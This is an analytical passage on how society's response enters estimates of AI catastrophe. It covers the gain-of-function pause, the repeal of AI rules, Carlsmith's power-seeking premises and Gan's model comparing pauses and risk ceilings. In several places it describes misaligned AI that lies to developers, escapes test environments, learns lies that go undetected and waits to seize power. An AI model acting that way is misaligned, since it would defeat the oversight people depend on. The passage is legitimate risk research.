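Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger traits. Some experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease so that scientists can learn how it might evolve. On October 17, 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause followed biosafety incidents at federal research facilities, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. The Department of Health and Human Services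 (HHS) said the pause would allow time to assess the research and develop a new policy.

The funding pause lasted 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it on December 19, 2017, the day HHS issued a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The framework covered any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic after enhancement, while the one it replaced had covered only certain H5N1 bird flu viruses. This was a partial ratchet, because the pause ended but the broader review remained.

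The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that only three proposals had gone through the review by the time of a 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and that the framework never defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that decided which studies needed review. According to HHS, two of the three proposals had already fallen under the 2014 pause. The low number might mean weak enforcement or few dangerous proposals. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had still not implemented the 2023 recommendations by December 2025.

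The restrictions then came back. An executive order in May 2025 called for stronger oversight, and in June the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The White House approved that policy on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition.

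None of the three formulas fits this history well. A set of accidents prompted the pause, but the government lifted it because officials had finished writing a policy, not because anyone had measured a fall in the danger. A model based on this case would give the response a planned end date, a weaker replacement and some chance of returning in a stricter form. A developer or government that paused AI development "until safeguards are ready" would be making a similar promise, and the promise's value would depend on the safeguards that followed.

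### AI rules since 2025

Several AI rules and pledges have also weakened, mostly through single decisions. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on its competitors. AI systems grew more capable over the same period, so none of these changes followed a drop in the danger.

Sudden reversals like these still approximately fit the decay formula. If a rule has a constant chance of repeal each month, its expected strength falls along the same curve as that of a rule that fades steadily. With a half-life of two doublings, averaging over the possible repeal dates gives a risk of 30.6 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for steady fading. But a modeller cannot estimate the half-life from a handful of cases that people noticed because they were reversals. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules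 for general-purpose models remained in force over the same period.

### The repeal trap

A successful policy can remove the evidence that it is needed. Suppose officials watch AI incidents, which are proportional to the hazard that remains after the response. In the worked example, the rule takes effect at x = 1/4 and cuts incidents by 90 percent. Officials then see few incidents and repeal it, and incidents rise tenfold. If they review the rule often, imposing it when incidents are above the trigger and lifting it when incidents are below, it is in force about half the time and the risk is 36.8 percent. This cycle does not depend on a delay, unlike the swings in the previous section.

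Hysteresis avoids the trap if the repeal level is low enough. Just after the rule takes effect, incidents fall to (1 − E) times the trigger, so the rule survives only if

c_off < (1 − E) × c_on.

With E = 0.9, the rule stays in force only if officials set the repeal level no higher than a tenth of the incident level that triggered it. If they set it at a fifth, the rule switches on and off until the hazard reaches x = 1/2 and stays on after that, which gives a risk of 26.2 percent. The more effective the rule, the lower the repeal level has to be. A perfect rule would eliminate incidents, so any repeal level above zero would lead to its repeal.

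Officials could try to correct the count by dividing it by 1 − E, but they would need to know E. If they believed the rule removed 80 percent of the hazard when it removed 90, they would underestimate the underlying danger by half. A better solution is to base repeal on a signal that the policy does not affect, such as the capability of a model tested without its safeguards. Such tests provide little evidence of whether the rule works, so incident counts remain useful for judging E.

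The trap may be rarer in legislatures than this reasoning suggests. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems. A party's unity and recent return to power explained repeals better. Companies and agencies, which can relax a safeguard without a vote, seem more prone to the trap.

### The case against ratchets

A ratchet avoids the trap completely, but it makes mistakes permanent. People write the first rules for a technology when they know least about it, and under a ratchet, every false alarm from an early trigger would leave a lasting restriction. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. That applies to harmful policies as much as good ones. Higgs sees the ratchet mainly as a loss of liberty.

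Strict rules can also block work that reduces danger. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the 2026 policy defines its categories so broadly that it will impede the US response to infectious diseases. GAO found broad agreement that gain-of-function research is risky, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. A permanent AI rule could similarly stop safety researchers from studying dangerous models.

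Lawmakers who know they cannot undo a rule may also wait longer before adopting it. In the worked example, a delay of one doubling would cancel a ratchet's advantage over an immediate response that fades with a half-life of two doublings.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, are one compromise. These laws do not always expire. *Lasting Legislation* reports that US tax law had more than a hundred such provisions at the start of this century, and that Congress renewed important ones at the end of 2010. For AI, basing renewal on incident counts would recreate the repeal trap, while basing it on capability tests could let legislators keep necessary rules and let mistaken ones expire.

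## Reducing society's response to one conditional probability

The response functions so far describe when a response starts, how strong it is and how long it lasts. Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk include none of these. Forecasters instead split the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. One or two of those probabilities represent society's response.

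### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) made an influential argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He estimated the probability that each premise would come true by 2070, given the premises before it.

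| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
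| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises is about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but the note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40 to 80 percent would double the total, so readers can't tell whether he had become more worried about the technology or about how people would respond to it.

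### Where the response enters

Society's response matters most in premise 5, which depends on whether people can contain AI systems before the loss of control becomes permanent. By that stage the systems have already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thinks the world might "get its act together" at that point, but he considers this far from certain.

Society's response also affects whether misaligned systems are deployed. In premise 3, regulation, legal liability and public backlash make a doubtful system less attractive to release. One of his main reasons for doubting premise 4 is that he expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure. A warning shot is unintended power-seeking, such as lying to developers or breaking out of a test environment, by a system weak enough for people to notice and correct the behavior. The Hugging Face incident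 of July 2026 resembles his examples.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why warning shots may not be enough. Developers might fix the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only lies that nobody detects. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts will fail, so warning shots could become rarer as the danger grows. In the worked example, suppose that incidents track the hazard up to x = 1/5 and then decline. A government waiting for incidents to reach the level that matches x = 1/4 would never act, and the risk would be 50 percent instead of 20.2. (This figure and the others below that come from the worked example or from invented probabilities are illustrative.)

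Competition weakens the response further, because developers may cut safety work short to keep up with each other. The more developers there are, the more likely that one of them is careless. Carlsmith does not think a race to the bottom is inevitable. He points out that drug companies compete to be first without abandoning safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and the market.

He also describes corrective feedback loops, in which an accident leads to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. These loops could fail if AI progress leaves too little time for them, if safe systems cost so much more that careful developers fall behind, or if misaligned systems behave well for years until seizing power is worth the risk. The probabilities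 of 65 and 40 percent combine the warning from accidents, the delay before society responds and the reasons its response might weaken.

### What one number leaves out

In the worked example, the probability that the response fails is the remaining risk divided by the 50 percent risk with no response. It is 0.40 in the baseline case, 0.63 with a lag of one hazard doubling, and 1.0 with a lag of two. A forecaster who puts this probability at 0.40 is therefore assuming something about the lag, perhaps without noticing.

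Quite different responses can have the same failure probability. The three in this table all give 0.40 when there is no lag.

| Response | No lag | Lag of 1 doubling | Lag of 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 90% of the hazard from x = 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Removes all of the hazard from x = 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Removes 67.5% of the hazard throughout, under rules already in force | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

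Three forecasters who each assumed a different one of these responses would appear to agree, but they would disagree about what happens if AI progress speeds up. If the hazard began to double twice as fast, a lag of one doubling would become a lag of two, so the first forecaster's estimate would rise from 0.63 to 1.0, while the third's would not change.

Premise 5 also mixes society's response with facts about the AI systems. Misaligned systems might fail to disempower humanity because people stop them, because they lack the computing power or factories they need, or because they never want that much power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an AI achieve many of its goals, the AI wouldn't necessarily pursue power no matter what it had to give up, since agents usually have several goals, some of which weigh against seeking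 power. Someone persuaded by this argument would give premise 5 a low probability even if they expected governments to do nothing.

### When the premises depend on each other

A more serious error arises when the same conditions make several premises more likely. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow.

| | Fast world | Slow world | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers deploy dangerous misaligned systems | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
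| The response fails, given that they do | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The true probability of both is 0.30, the average of 0.54 and 0.06. Multiplying the averages of the two probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is a fifth too low. The difference between 0.30 and 0.24 is the covariance of the two probabilities, which measures how much they vary together.

The second step should use the chance that the response fails given that developers have deployed dangerous systems. Such a deployment is three times as likely in the fast world, so learning of one raises the probability of the fast world from 0.5 to 0.75. The chance of failure is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the correct answer is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

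Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying their probabilities gives the right answer if people fully account for the earlier premises when estimating each one. He warns that they may not, because it is hard to imagine having learned that those premises are true. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is enough for challenging them one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities would require restoring the conditions.

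The dependence can also run the other way, because widespread failures might alarm people and produce a stronger response. If the response failed with probability 0.3 in the world with more dangerous deployments and 0.9 in the other, the joint risk would be 0.18, and multiplying the averages would overstate it. Modellers therefore have to decide whether the things that make AI dangerous also weaken the response. Fast progress probably does both, while visible accidents increase the harm but may strengthen the response.

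### Does splitting the argument lower the estimate?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he attributes part of the difference to the "multi-stage fallacy", in which people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50 percent. Six steps then pull the answer towards 1 in 64 and three steps towards 1 in 8, whatever the subject. He notes that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares's own estimate was 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six, and he suspected he had not fully corrected for this effect.

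Soares also objects that Carlsmith allows many ways for humanity to survive but only one way for catastrophe to happen. He sketches the reverse argument, in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three. If there were an even chance of surviving when at least one was missing, the total chance of survival would be 61 percent.

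Their deeper disagreement is about the response. Soares thinks few AI failures would cause trillions of dollars of damage without killing everyone, so there may be no large warning shot to respond to. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. His evidence was Covid-19, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics that had not led to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. The American prohibition of July 2026 is a stronger response than his argument suggests, but it came more than six years after the pandemic began and is only one government's policy.

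Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but he thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, the world could respond with research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds, but said such a partial disaster was too unlikely to count on. Still, Carlsmith said he was considering revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might lead to full disempowerment more often than he had assumed.

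The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, made a related criticism. He thinks the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. He suggests instead estimating the chance that the world reaches a stable, safe state in which no developer will ever deploy a system that does. A high probability of failure feels overconfident for one system but may be reasonable for many developers, because their risks accumulate.

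Carlsmith objected that this would bring in many other subjects, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that forecasters still need to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. The worked example avoids this problem only by assuming that the danger ends with the risky period. A response that holds for a few years and then lapses would count as a success in the example, but not by Lifland's standard.

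### The spread of the numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent (Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to do the same. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, according to Carlsmith's summary, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

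Premises 4 and 5 cover most of society's response. The next table multiplies each person's figures for these two premises, then substitutes the product for Carlsmith's own and keeps his figures for the other four. It includes the ten reviewers who gave a separate figure for each. The calculation is rough because each reviewer's figures were conditional on their own view of the earlier premises.

| Whose figures for premises 4 and 5 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both | Carlsmith's total with these figures |
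|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 16.9% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 14.2% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 14.1% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1.8% |
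| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Excluding the last two rows, these two premises alone move the estimate from about 2 to 17 percent. The reviewers' comments suggest that much of this disagreement is about the shape and timing of the response. Kokotajlo wrote that a lot of optimism depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones might not occur. Unless AI progress suddenly accelerated or many systems deceived people together for a long time, Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy, partly because defenders could limit access to computing power and use AI themselves. The anonymous reviewer gave premise 4 10 percent, trusting warning shots and feedback loops to prevent large failures, but gave disempowerment 90 percent if such a failure happened anyway. Nanda asked Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate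 premise.

The superforecasters gave premise 6 a probability of 40 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 95. Their estimates for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 percent, so their overall estimate of 1 percent is higher than the product of all six. One possible reason for this gap is that forecasters who were more worried about one premise were also more worried about others.

When asked more directly, the same group gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4 percent chance of catastrophe, more than twice their estimate from the six premises. Soares would expect splitting an argument into more steps to lower the estimate, although the later deadline of 2200 could explain some or all of the difference.

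### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead split the problem by the ways humanity might survive. Their model has four layers of protection, and Grossi (2025) examines it in *What are the odds?*

- Technical plateau (T): scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau (C): humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
- Alignment (A): the goals of extremely powerful AI keep it from destroying humanity.
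- Oversight (O): people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity.

The second and fourth layers are mainly society's response. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail).

If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25 percent.

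Grossi argues that someone with no information should give a higher figure, because the layers overlap. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on alignment, then oversight fails 75 percent of the time once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4 percent. A successful ban is also a crude method of oversight. If there are three equally likely methods of oversight, one that needs alignment, one that needs a ban and one that needs neither, the risk is 10.4 percent.

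This is the dependence problem again. The direction of the change is better supported than its size, because Grossi's exact figures depend on how he divides up the methods. If two of four equally likely methods needed neither alignment nor a ban, the risk would go back to 9.4 percent. He also acknowledges that assigning equal probabilities to unknown options is controversial.

Grossi also describes a feedback that the four layers cannot represent. A warning shot might lead to a ban that cuts off funding for AI research. If powerful AI then emerged anyway, largely by improving itself, people would understand it less well and their oversight methods would be out of date. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents slowed research that might have produced safer reactors.

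How much this feedback matters depends on how likely the ban is to succeed. If no one attempts a ban, the other three layers give a risk of 12.5 percent. If a ban has an even chance of working, trying it lowers the risk unless a failed attempt makes oversight certain to fail. If it has only a 10 percent chance, the gain disappears once a failed attempt raises the chance that oversight fails from 50 to about 56 percent. Grossi doesn't estimate the size of the feedback, so his argument counts mainly against bans that are unlikely to work.

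### MTAIR

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to restore some of the missing structure. It turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model with about 150 parts, in which users can enter their own probabilities or use the reviewers'. The model replaces single probabilities with distributions fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. It also lets users give weight to broader arguments, such as the general unreliability of long-range forecasts.

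These additions represent uncertainty better, but they don't describe how a response unfolds. The main calculation is still a product of six probabilities with no lag or trigger. Wider distributions also do not fix the dependence problem unless the premises vary together. In the example of the two worlds, if the two probabilities varied independently, their average product would still be 0.24. Carlsmith had tried sampling from ranges for his own premises and noted that this missed some correlations. With all low or all high entries his total ran from about 1 to 40 percent. (A later section covers Bates's uncertainty analyses of the same premises.)

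To put one probability on premise 4, participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model had to average over worlds where aligned AI already helps with defence, worlds where warning shots have led to a strong response, worlds where a misaligned system appears too suddenly for anyone to react, and worlds where slow progress still leaves every system misaligned. They also found that some scenarios would not naturally pass through a trillion dollars of damage. For example, an AI might gain its power legally, in which case there would be no incident to trigger a policy response.

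### The case for one number

Readers who disagree with Carlsmith about the response can replace his single probability of 40 percent and recalculate the total in a few seconds. A model with a trigger, a lag and a maximum effect requires several guesses that few people can defend. Carlsmith says his numbers should be held lightly, but he prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk", which hide disagreement. In a forum discussion of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he also argued that not breaking a claim into steps can conceal how many separate things have to happen for it to come true.

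A single probability can also reflect the dynamics. In the example of the two worlds, 0.75 is the exact probability that the response fails once dangerous systems have been deployed, and a forecaster could reach it by thinking carefully about both worlds, without writing down a function. One defence of the MTAIR approach is that technical questions need technical models, while political questions, such as the chance of a war over Taiwan, call for expert judgment and war games rather than equations.

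The number becomes misleading when conditions change. If it became clear that AI progress was fast, a forecaster who raised the chance of dangerous deployment to 0.6 but kept 0.75 for the response would estimate a joint risk of 0.45 instead of the correct 0.54. If progress turned out to be slow, the same forecaster would estimate 0.15 instead of 0.06. The error is proportionally larger in the slow case, where the estimate is two and a half times the correct figure.

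In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested remedying this by turning the factors that link the premises into premises themselves. Examples included fast AI progress and civilisation's general incompetence at handling its problems. A forecaster could then publish the chances of fast and slow progress, with a separate failure probability for each (0.9 and 0.3 in the example). Readers could still check the multiplication by hand, and could update the estimate when they learned how fast AI was improving.

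## AI models that compare rules for slowing development

Economic models of AI development calculate the probability of catastrophe under a specific rule, such as a pause or a limit on monthly risk, whereas a forecaster can estimate the probability that society's response fails without saying what that response would be. Gan's paper on risk ceilings compares six rules using the same equations and starting danger, so the differences between its results come from the rules.

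### The equations

The model follows one AI developer from AI that automates coding (capability F = 0) to AI that outperforms top experts (F = 1). The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and a rule changes that division. Four equations then determine the risk.

1. Total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developer does.
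2. Capability grows at the speed dF/dt = φ(F) × √Q, where Q is the computing power used for capability research. Quadrupling Q doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, because better models speed up the research on their successors.
3. Safety knowledge S grows at the speed dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s) a month, with y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05). Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and a is the productivity of that research, which equals 1 in the main scenario.
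4. The hazard is [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard and k is the transition hazard per unit of capability.

At full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Research becomes 28 times faster over 18 months. Capability rises through the upper half of its scale in the last three months, when three quarters of the cumulative hazard builds up.

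Adding 0.693 to S halves the hazard. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, each month of it lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Giving it all computing power makes learning only 2.74 times faster, because half of learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Protection therefore depends mainly on how long the research lasts. In the worked example, a full response removes 90 percent of the hazard at once. In this model, the same reduction takes about 27 months of research at the usual share, or about 10 months with all computing power.

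### Judgments from the AI Futures Project

Gan takes five figures from the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals. Two are the illustrative risks of 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a safety-case regime, the cap on assessed risk described earlier. The other three are 18 months from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed, three leading companies, and about 12 months of possible delay for the leading country. The delay is limited to about 12 months because a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

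No measurement supports any of these figures. The fitted productivity of safety research also depends on treating the safety-case regime as an initial 12-month pause in which computing power stays constant.

### Six rules

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow a leading developer, with example settings:

- a pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (70 percent) and for published safety research (25 percent);
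- a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old;
- a cap on existential risk of 1 percent per company per month.

Gan adds a pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. Gan also adds a safety floor, which moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing capability research. For a fair comparison, every rule except the safety floor delays development by at most 12 months at any level of capability. The table gives the results.

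| Rule | Setting | Risk (75% at full speed) | Change in risk if safety research yields nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 25% of computing power to safety, 7.7% to capability research | 16.4% | +5.4 points |
| Pause with safety research | 12 months from month 1.5 | 20.2% | −4.9 points |
| Safety floor | Customers' computing power moves to safety research | 45.9% | None |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | 12 months from month 10 | 62.7% | −3.6 points |
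| Risk ceiling | 0.049 a month for the three companies together | 64.5% | Development never finishes |
| Lag on research models | AI research uses the model of 21 months earlier | 68.2% | +16.8 points |

Only the ceiling on hazard adjusts to the level of danger. It doesn't restrict the developer until the hazard reaches the limit, and then it slows development just enough to keep the hazard at that limit. The other rules set in advance how the developer uses its computing power or which models it can use for research, and they stay the same whether the danger turns out higher or lower than expected.

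Compute floors and the pause with safety research do best because they start early and leave time for knowledge to build up before the last three months. The ceiling has no effect until month 13.1. By then, according to the model's equations, about 15 percent of the full-speed cumulative hazard, or 0.20, has accumulated. The developer then spends about 17 more months at the ceiling, which adds 17 × 0.049, or 0.83. The total cumulative hazard of 1.03 corresponds to a risk of about 64 percent.

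The ceiling starts about 4.6 doublings of the hazard before the end of the full-speed path. That is early when measured in doublings, but those doublings take only five months. In the worked example, the safeguards are ready when the response starts, so the margin that matters is the number of doublings. When regulators rely on research that has not yet happened, they also need enough months for that research.

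### Fixed hazard or fixed dates

A ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary, while a fixed division of computing power fixes the delay and lets the hazard vary. Under a fixed division, a developer reaches each level of capability on the same date whether or not its safety research works, because neither safety knowledge nor its productivity appears in the equation for capability. Gan compares the choice between these rules to the choice in environmental policy between a tax, which fixes the price of pollution, and a quota, which fixes the amount.

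The next table shows what happens when safety research is less productive than expected. Gan rescales the danger in each row so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under compute floors | Risk under compute floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16.4% |
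| Half | 25 months | 81.6% | 12 months | 40.3% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95.1% | 12 months | 59.7% |

When research is weak, the ceiling on monthly risk raises total risk above its full-speed level, because the developer faces a risk of nearly 5 percent a month while it waits to learn enough to continue. The ceiling limits total risk only weakly, since a developer that stayed at it for all 30 months that the deadline allows would face a total risk of 77 percent.

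The result depends on the rescaling, because someone who learns that safety research is half as productive might also conclude that full speed is more dangerous. If the danger of each model before any safety work stays the same, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk from 75 to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. The delay is even longer, at 33 months. The ceiling misses the 12-month deadline in both versions.

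### Preparing for the ceiling

A developer could meet the same ceiling by learning before the hazard reaches it. Gan first works out how much learning the ceiling requires.

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. To bring it down to the ceiling, S must reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05.
3. With all computing power in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months.
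4. The developer has 30 months (18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay). If productivity were below 17.2/30 = 0.57 of its value in the main scenario, no rule could keep both the ceiling and the deadline.

This is a minimum, since the developer also needs computing power to advance capability. Under a plan that Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50, and put the rest into safety. It reaches every level of capability exactly a year later than it would at full speed. With this plan, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the main value. The risk is 8 percent at that productivity and 2 percent at the main value. The paper does not establish whether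 any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

This safety leaves customers without service for 30 months and reduces the value of services over five years by 13 percent. A version that loses less value requires the full productivity of the main scenario. The developer learns for 7.5 months, then divides its computing power between capability research (21 percent), safety research (40 percent) and customers (39 percent). This version loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the risk is 8 percent.

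In the first table, the plan that finishes 7.5 months late and the reactive ceiling meet the same limit on monthly hazard. The plan has a risk of 8 percent, while the reactive developer finishes 12 months late with a risk of 64.5 percent. An estimate that assumes "the government will cap the risk" is therefore missing an important assumption about whether developers prepare for the cap or wait until they reach it.

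This also shows a weakness in how Gan chose the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent refers to a regime that caps risk, which is closer to a ceiling than to a pause, but the reactive ceiling in the model leaves a risk of 64.5 percent. If productivity is 1.5 times the chosen value, the ceiling leaves a risk of 14.9 percent, so matching the 40 percent would require productivity somewhere between 1 and 1.5 times that value. With this higher productivity, every rule in the first table would look more effective.

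### Why late pauses backfire

Gan gives a simple formula for the value of pausing for a short time. Let A be the cumulative hazard still to come, m the knowledge that the developer gains per month of pause, and w the state hazard of its current model. A month of pause then reduces cumulative hazard by about

m × A − w.

A month's pause adds safety knowledge that lowers later hazard, but the current model stays dangerous in the meantime. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, the net reduction in cumulative hazard is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The net reduction becomes negative at month 15.9, when about two thirds of the full-speed cumulative hazard is still to come. From then on, the current model's state hazard adds more during the pause than the roughly 0.08 that a month of research would remove. If all capability researchers' computing power goes to safety research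 during the pause, the net reduction becomes negative slightly later, at month 16.7.

These dates assume that the developer resumes at the pace it would have had without the pause. It might go faster, because its computing power keeps growing while it waits. In that case, an early pause reduces risk even if nobody learns anything from it. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard during the pause, but the developer then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly, which reduces it by 0.201, so the risk falls by 4.7 points. The two effects cancel for a pause starting at month 12.8, and a pause starting at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

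Compute floors and the lag on research models raise the risk in this case because they only slow the developer down, which adds state hazard, the risk that builds up over time. The lag raises the risk more than compute floors do because it slows development most near the end, when models are most dangerous.

The benefit of catching up quickly depends on the model's assumption that transition hazard per month is proportional to speed, which many people would question. Under this assumption, moving twice as fast for half as long carries the same total risk. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider possible, catching up quickly could add more risk than it removes. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that computing power left unused during an international agreement could make development very fast once the agreement ends.

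Pausing later could also have an advantage if stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by assuming that productivity triples over the period and that half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to begin a 12-month pause with safety research then moves from the start to month 9.2, but this lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. With either assumption alone, starting immediately is best or almost best.

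This makes pauses triggered by visible danger less attractive. A government that waits for a serious incident is more likely to pause when the current model is already dangerous, which is when pausing is most harmful. Restricting the use of that model during the pause would help by lowering w.

### Ten versions of the technology

Gan also reruns the rules under ten versions of the safety technology, including the main scenario. In three of them, safety research is a quarter, half or 1.5 times as productive. In others, safety research improves with stronger models or with more computing power, half of the knowledge is lost, a fifth of safety computing power also advances capability, or danger continues after the period ends. In each version, the full-speed risk is 75 percent and every rule except the safety floor uses a year of delay.

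| Rule | Smallest fall in risk (points) | Largest fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15 | 71 |
| Pause with safety research | 21 | 68 |
| Safety floor | 7 | 44 |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | 6 | 17 |
| Risk ceiling | −24 (a rise) | 74 |
| Lag on research models | −12 (a rise) | 36 |

The ceiling raises the risk in four of the ten versions. It is the best rule in two, where safety research improves with capability or with computing power and delay near the end is worth more. Compute floors are best in six versions, and the pause with safety research is best in the other two.

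Under the ceiling, changing the assumptions about the technology moves the estimate by 98 points, from 1 percent to over 99. That is about twice the effect of choosing between the ceiling and the floors, which moves the main estimate by 48 points, from 64.5 to 16.4 percent. The technology hardly matters for the pause that sends all computing power to customers, because that pause does little in any version.

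The ten versions are a set of tests, not a sample of what is likely, so the number of versions in which a rule wins does not measure the probability that it is best.

### A ceiling and a pause in the worked example

The worked example also shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. Suppose the hazard doubles every six months, the risk with no response is 50 percent, and the only safeguard is the knowledge people gain through delay. As in Gan's scenario, each month of delay removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. Regulators can impose either a 12-month pause at x = 1/4 or a ceiling that keeps the hazard from rising above its level at that point, about 0.02 a month. The table gives the illustrative risks, with the delay under the ceiling in brackets.

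| Productivity of safety research | Pause, all transition hazard | Pause, all state hazard | Ceiling, all transition hazard | Ceiling, all state hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% a month | 30.1% | 39.8% | 43.1% (8 months) | 52.1% (16 months) |
| Half as productive | 38.3% | 48.9% | 45.6% (10 months) | 65.3% (32 months) |
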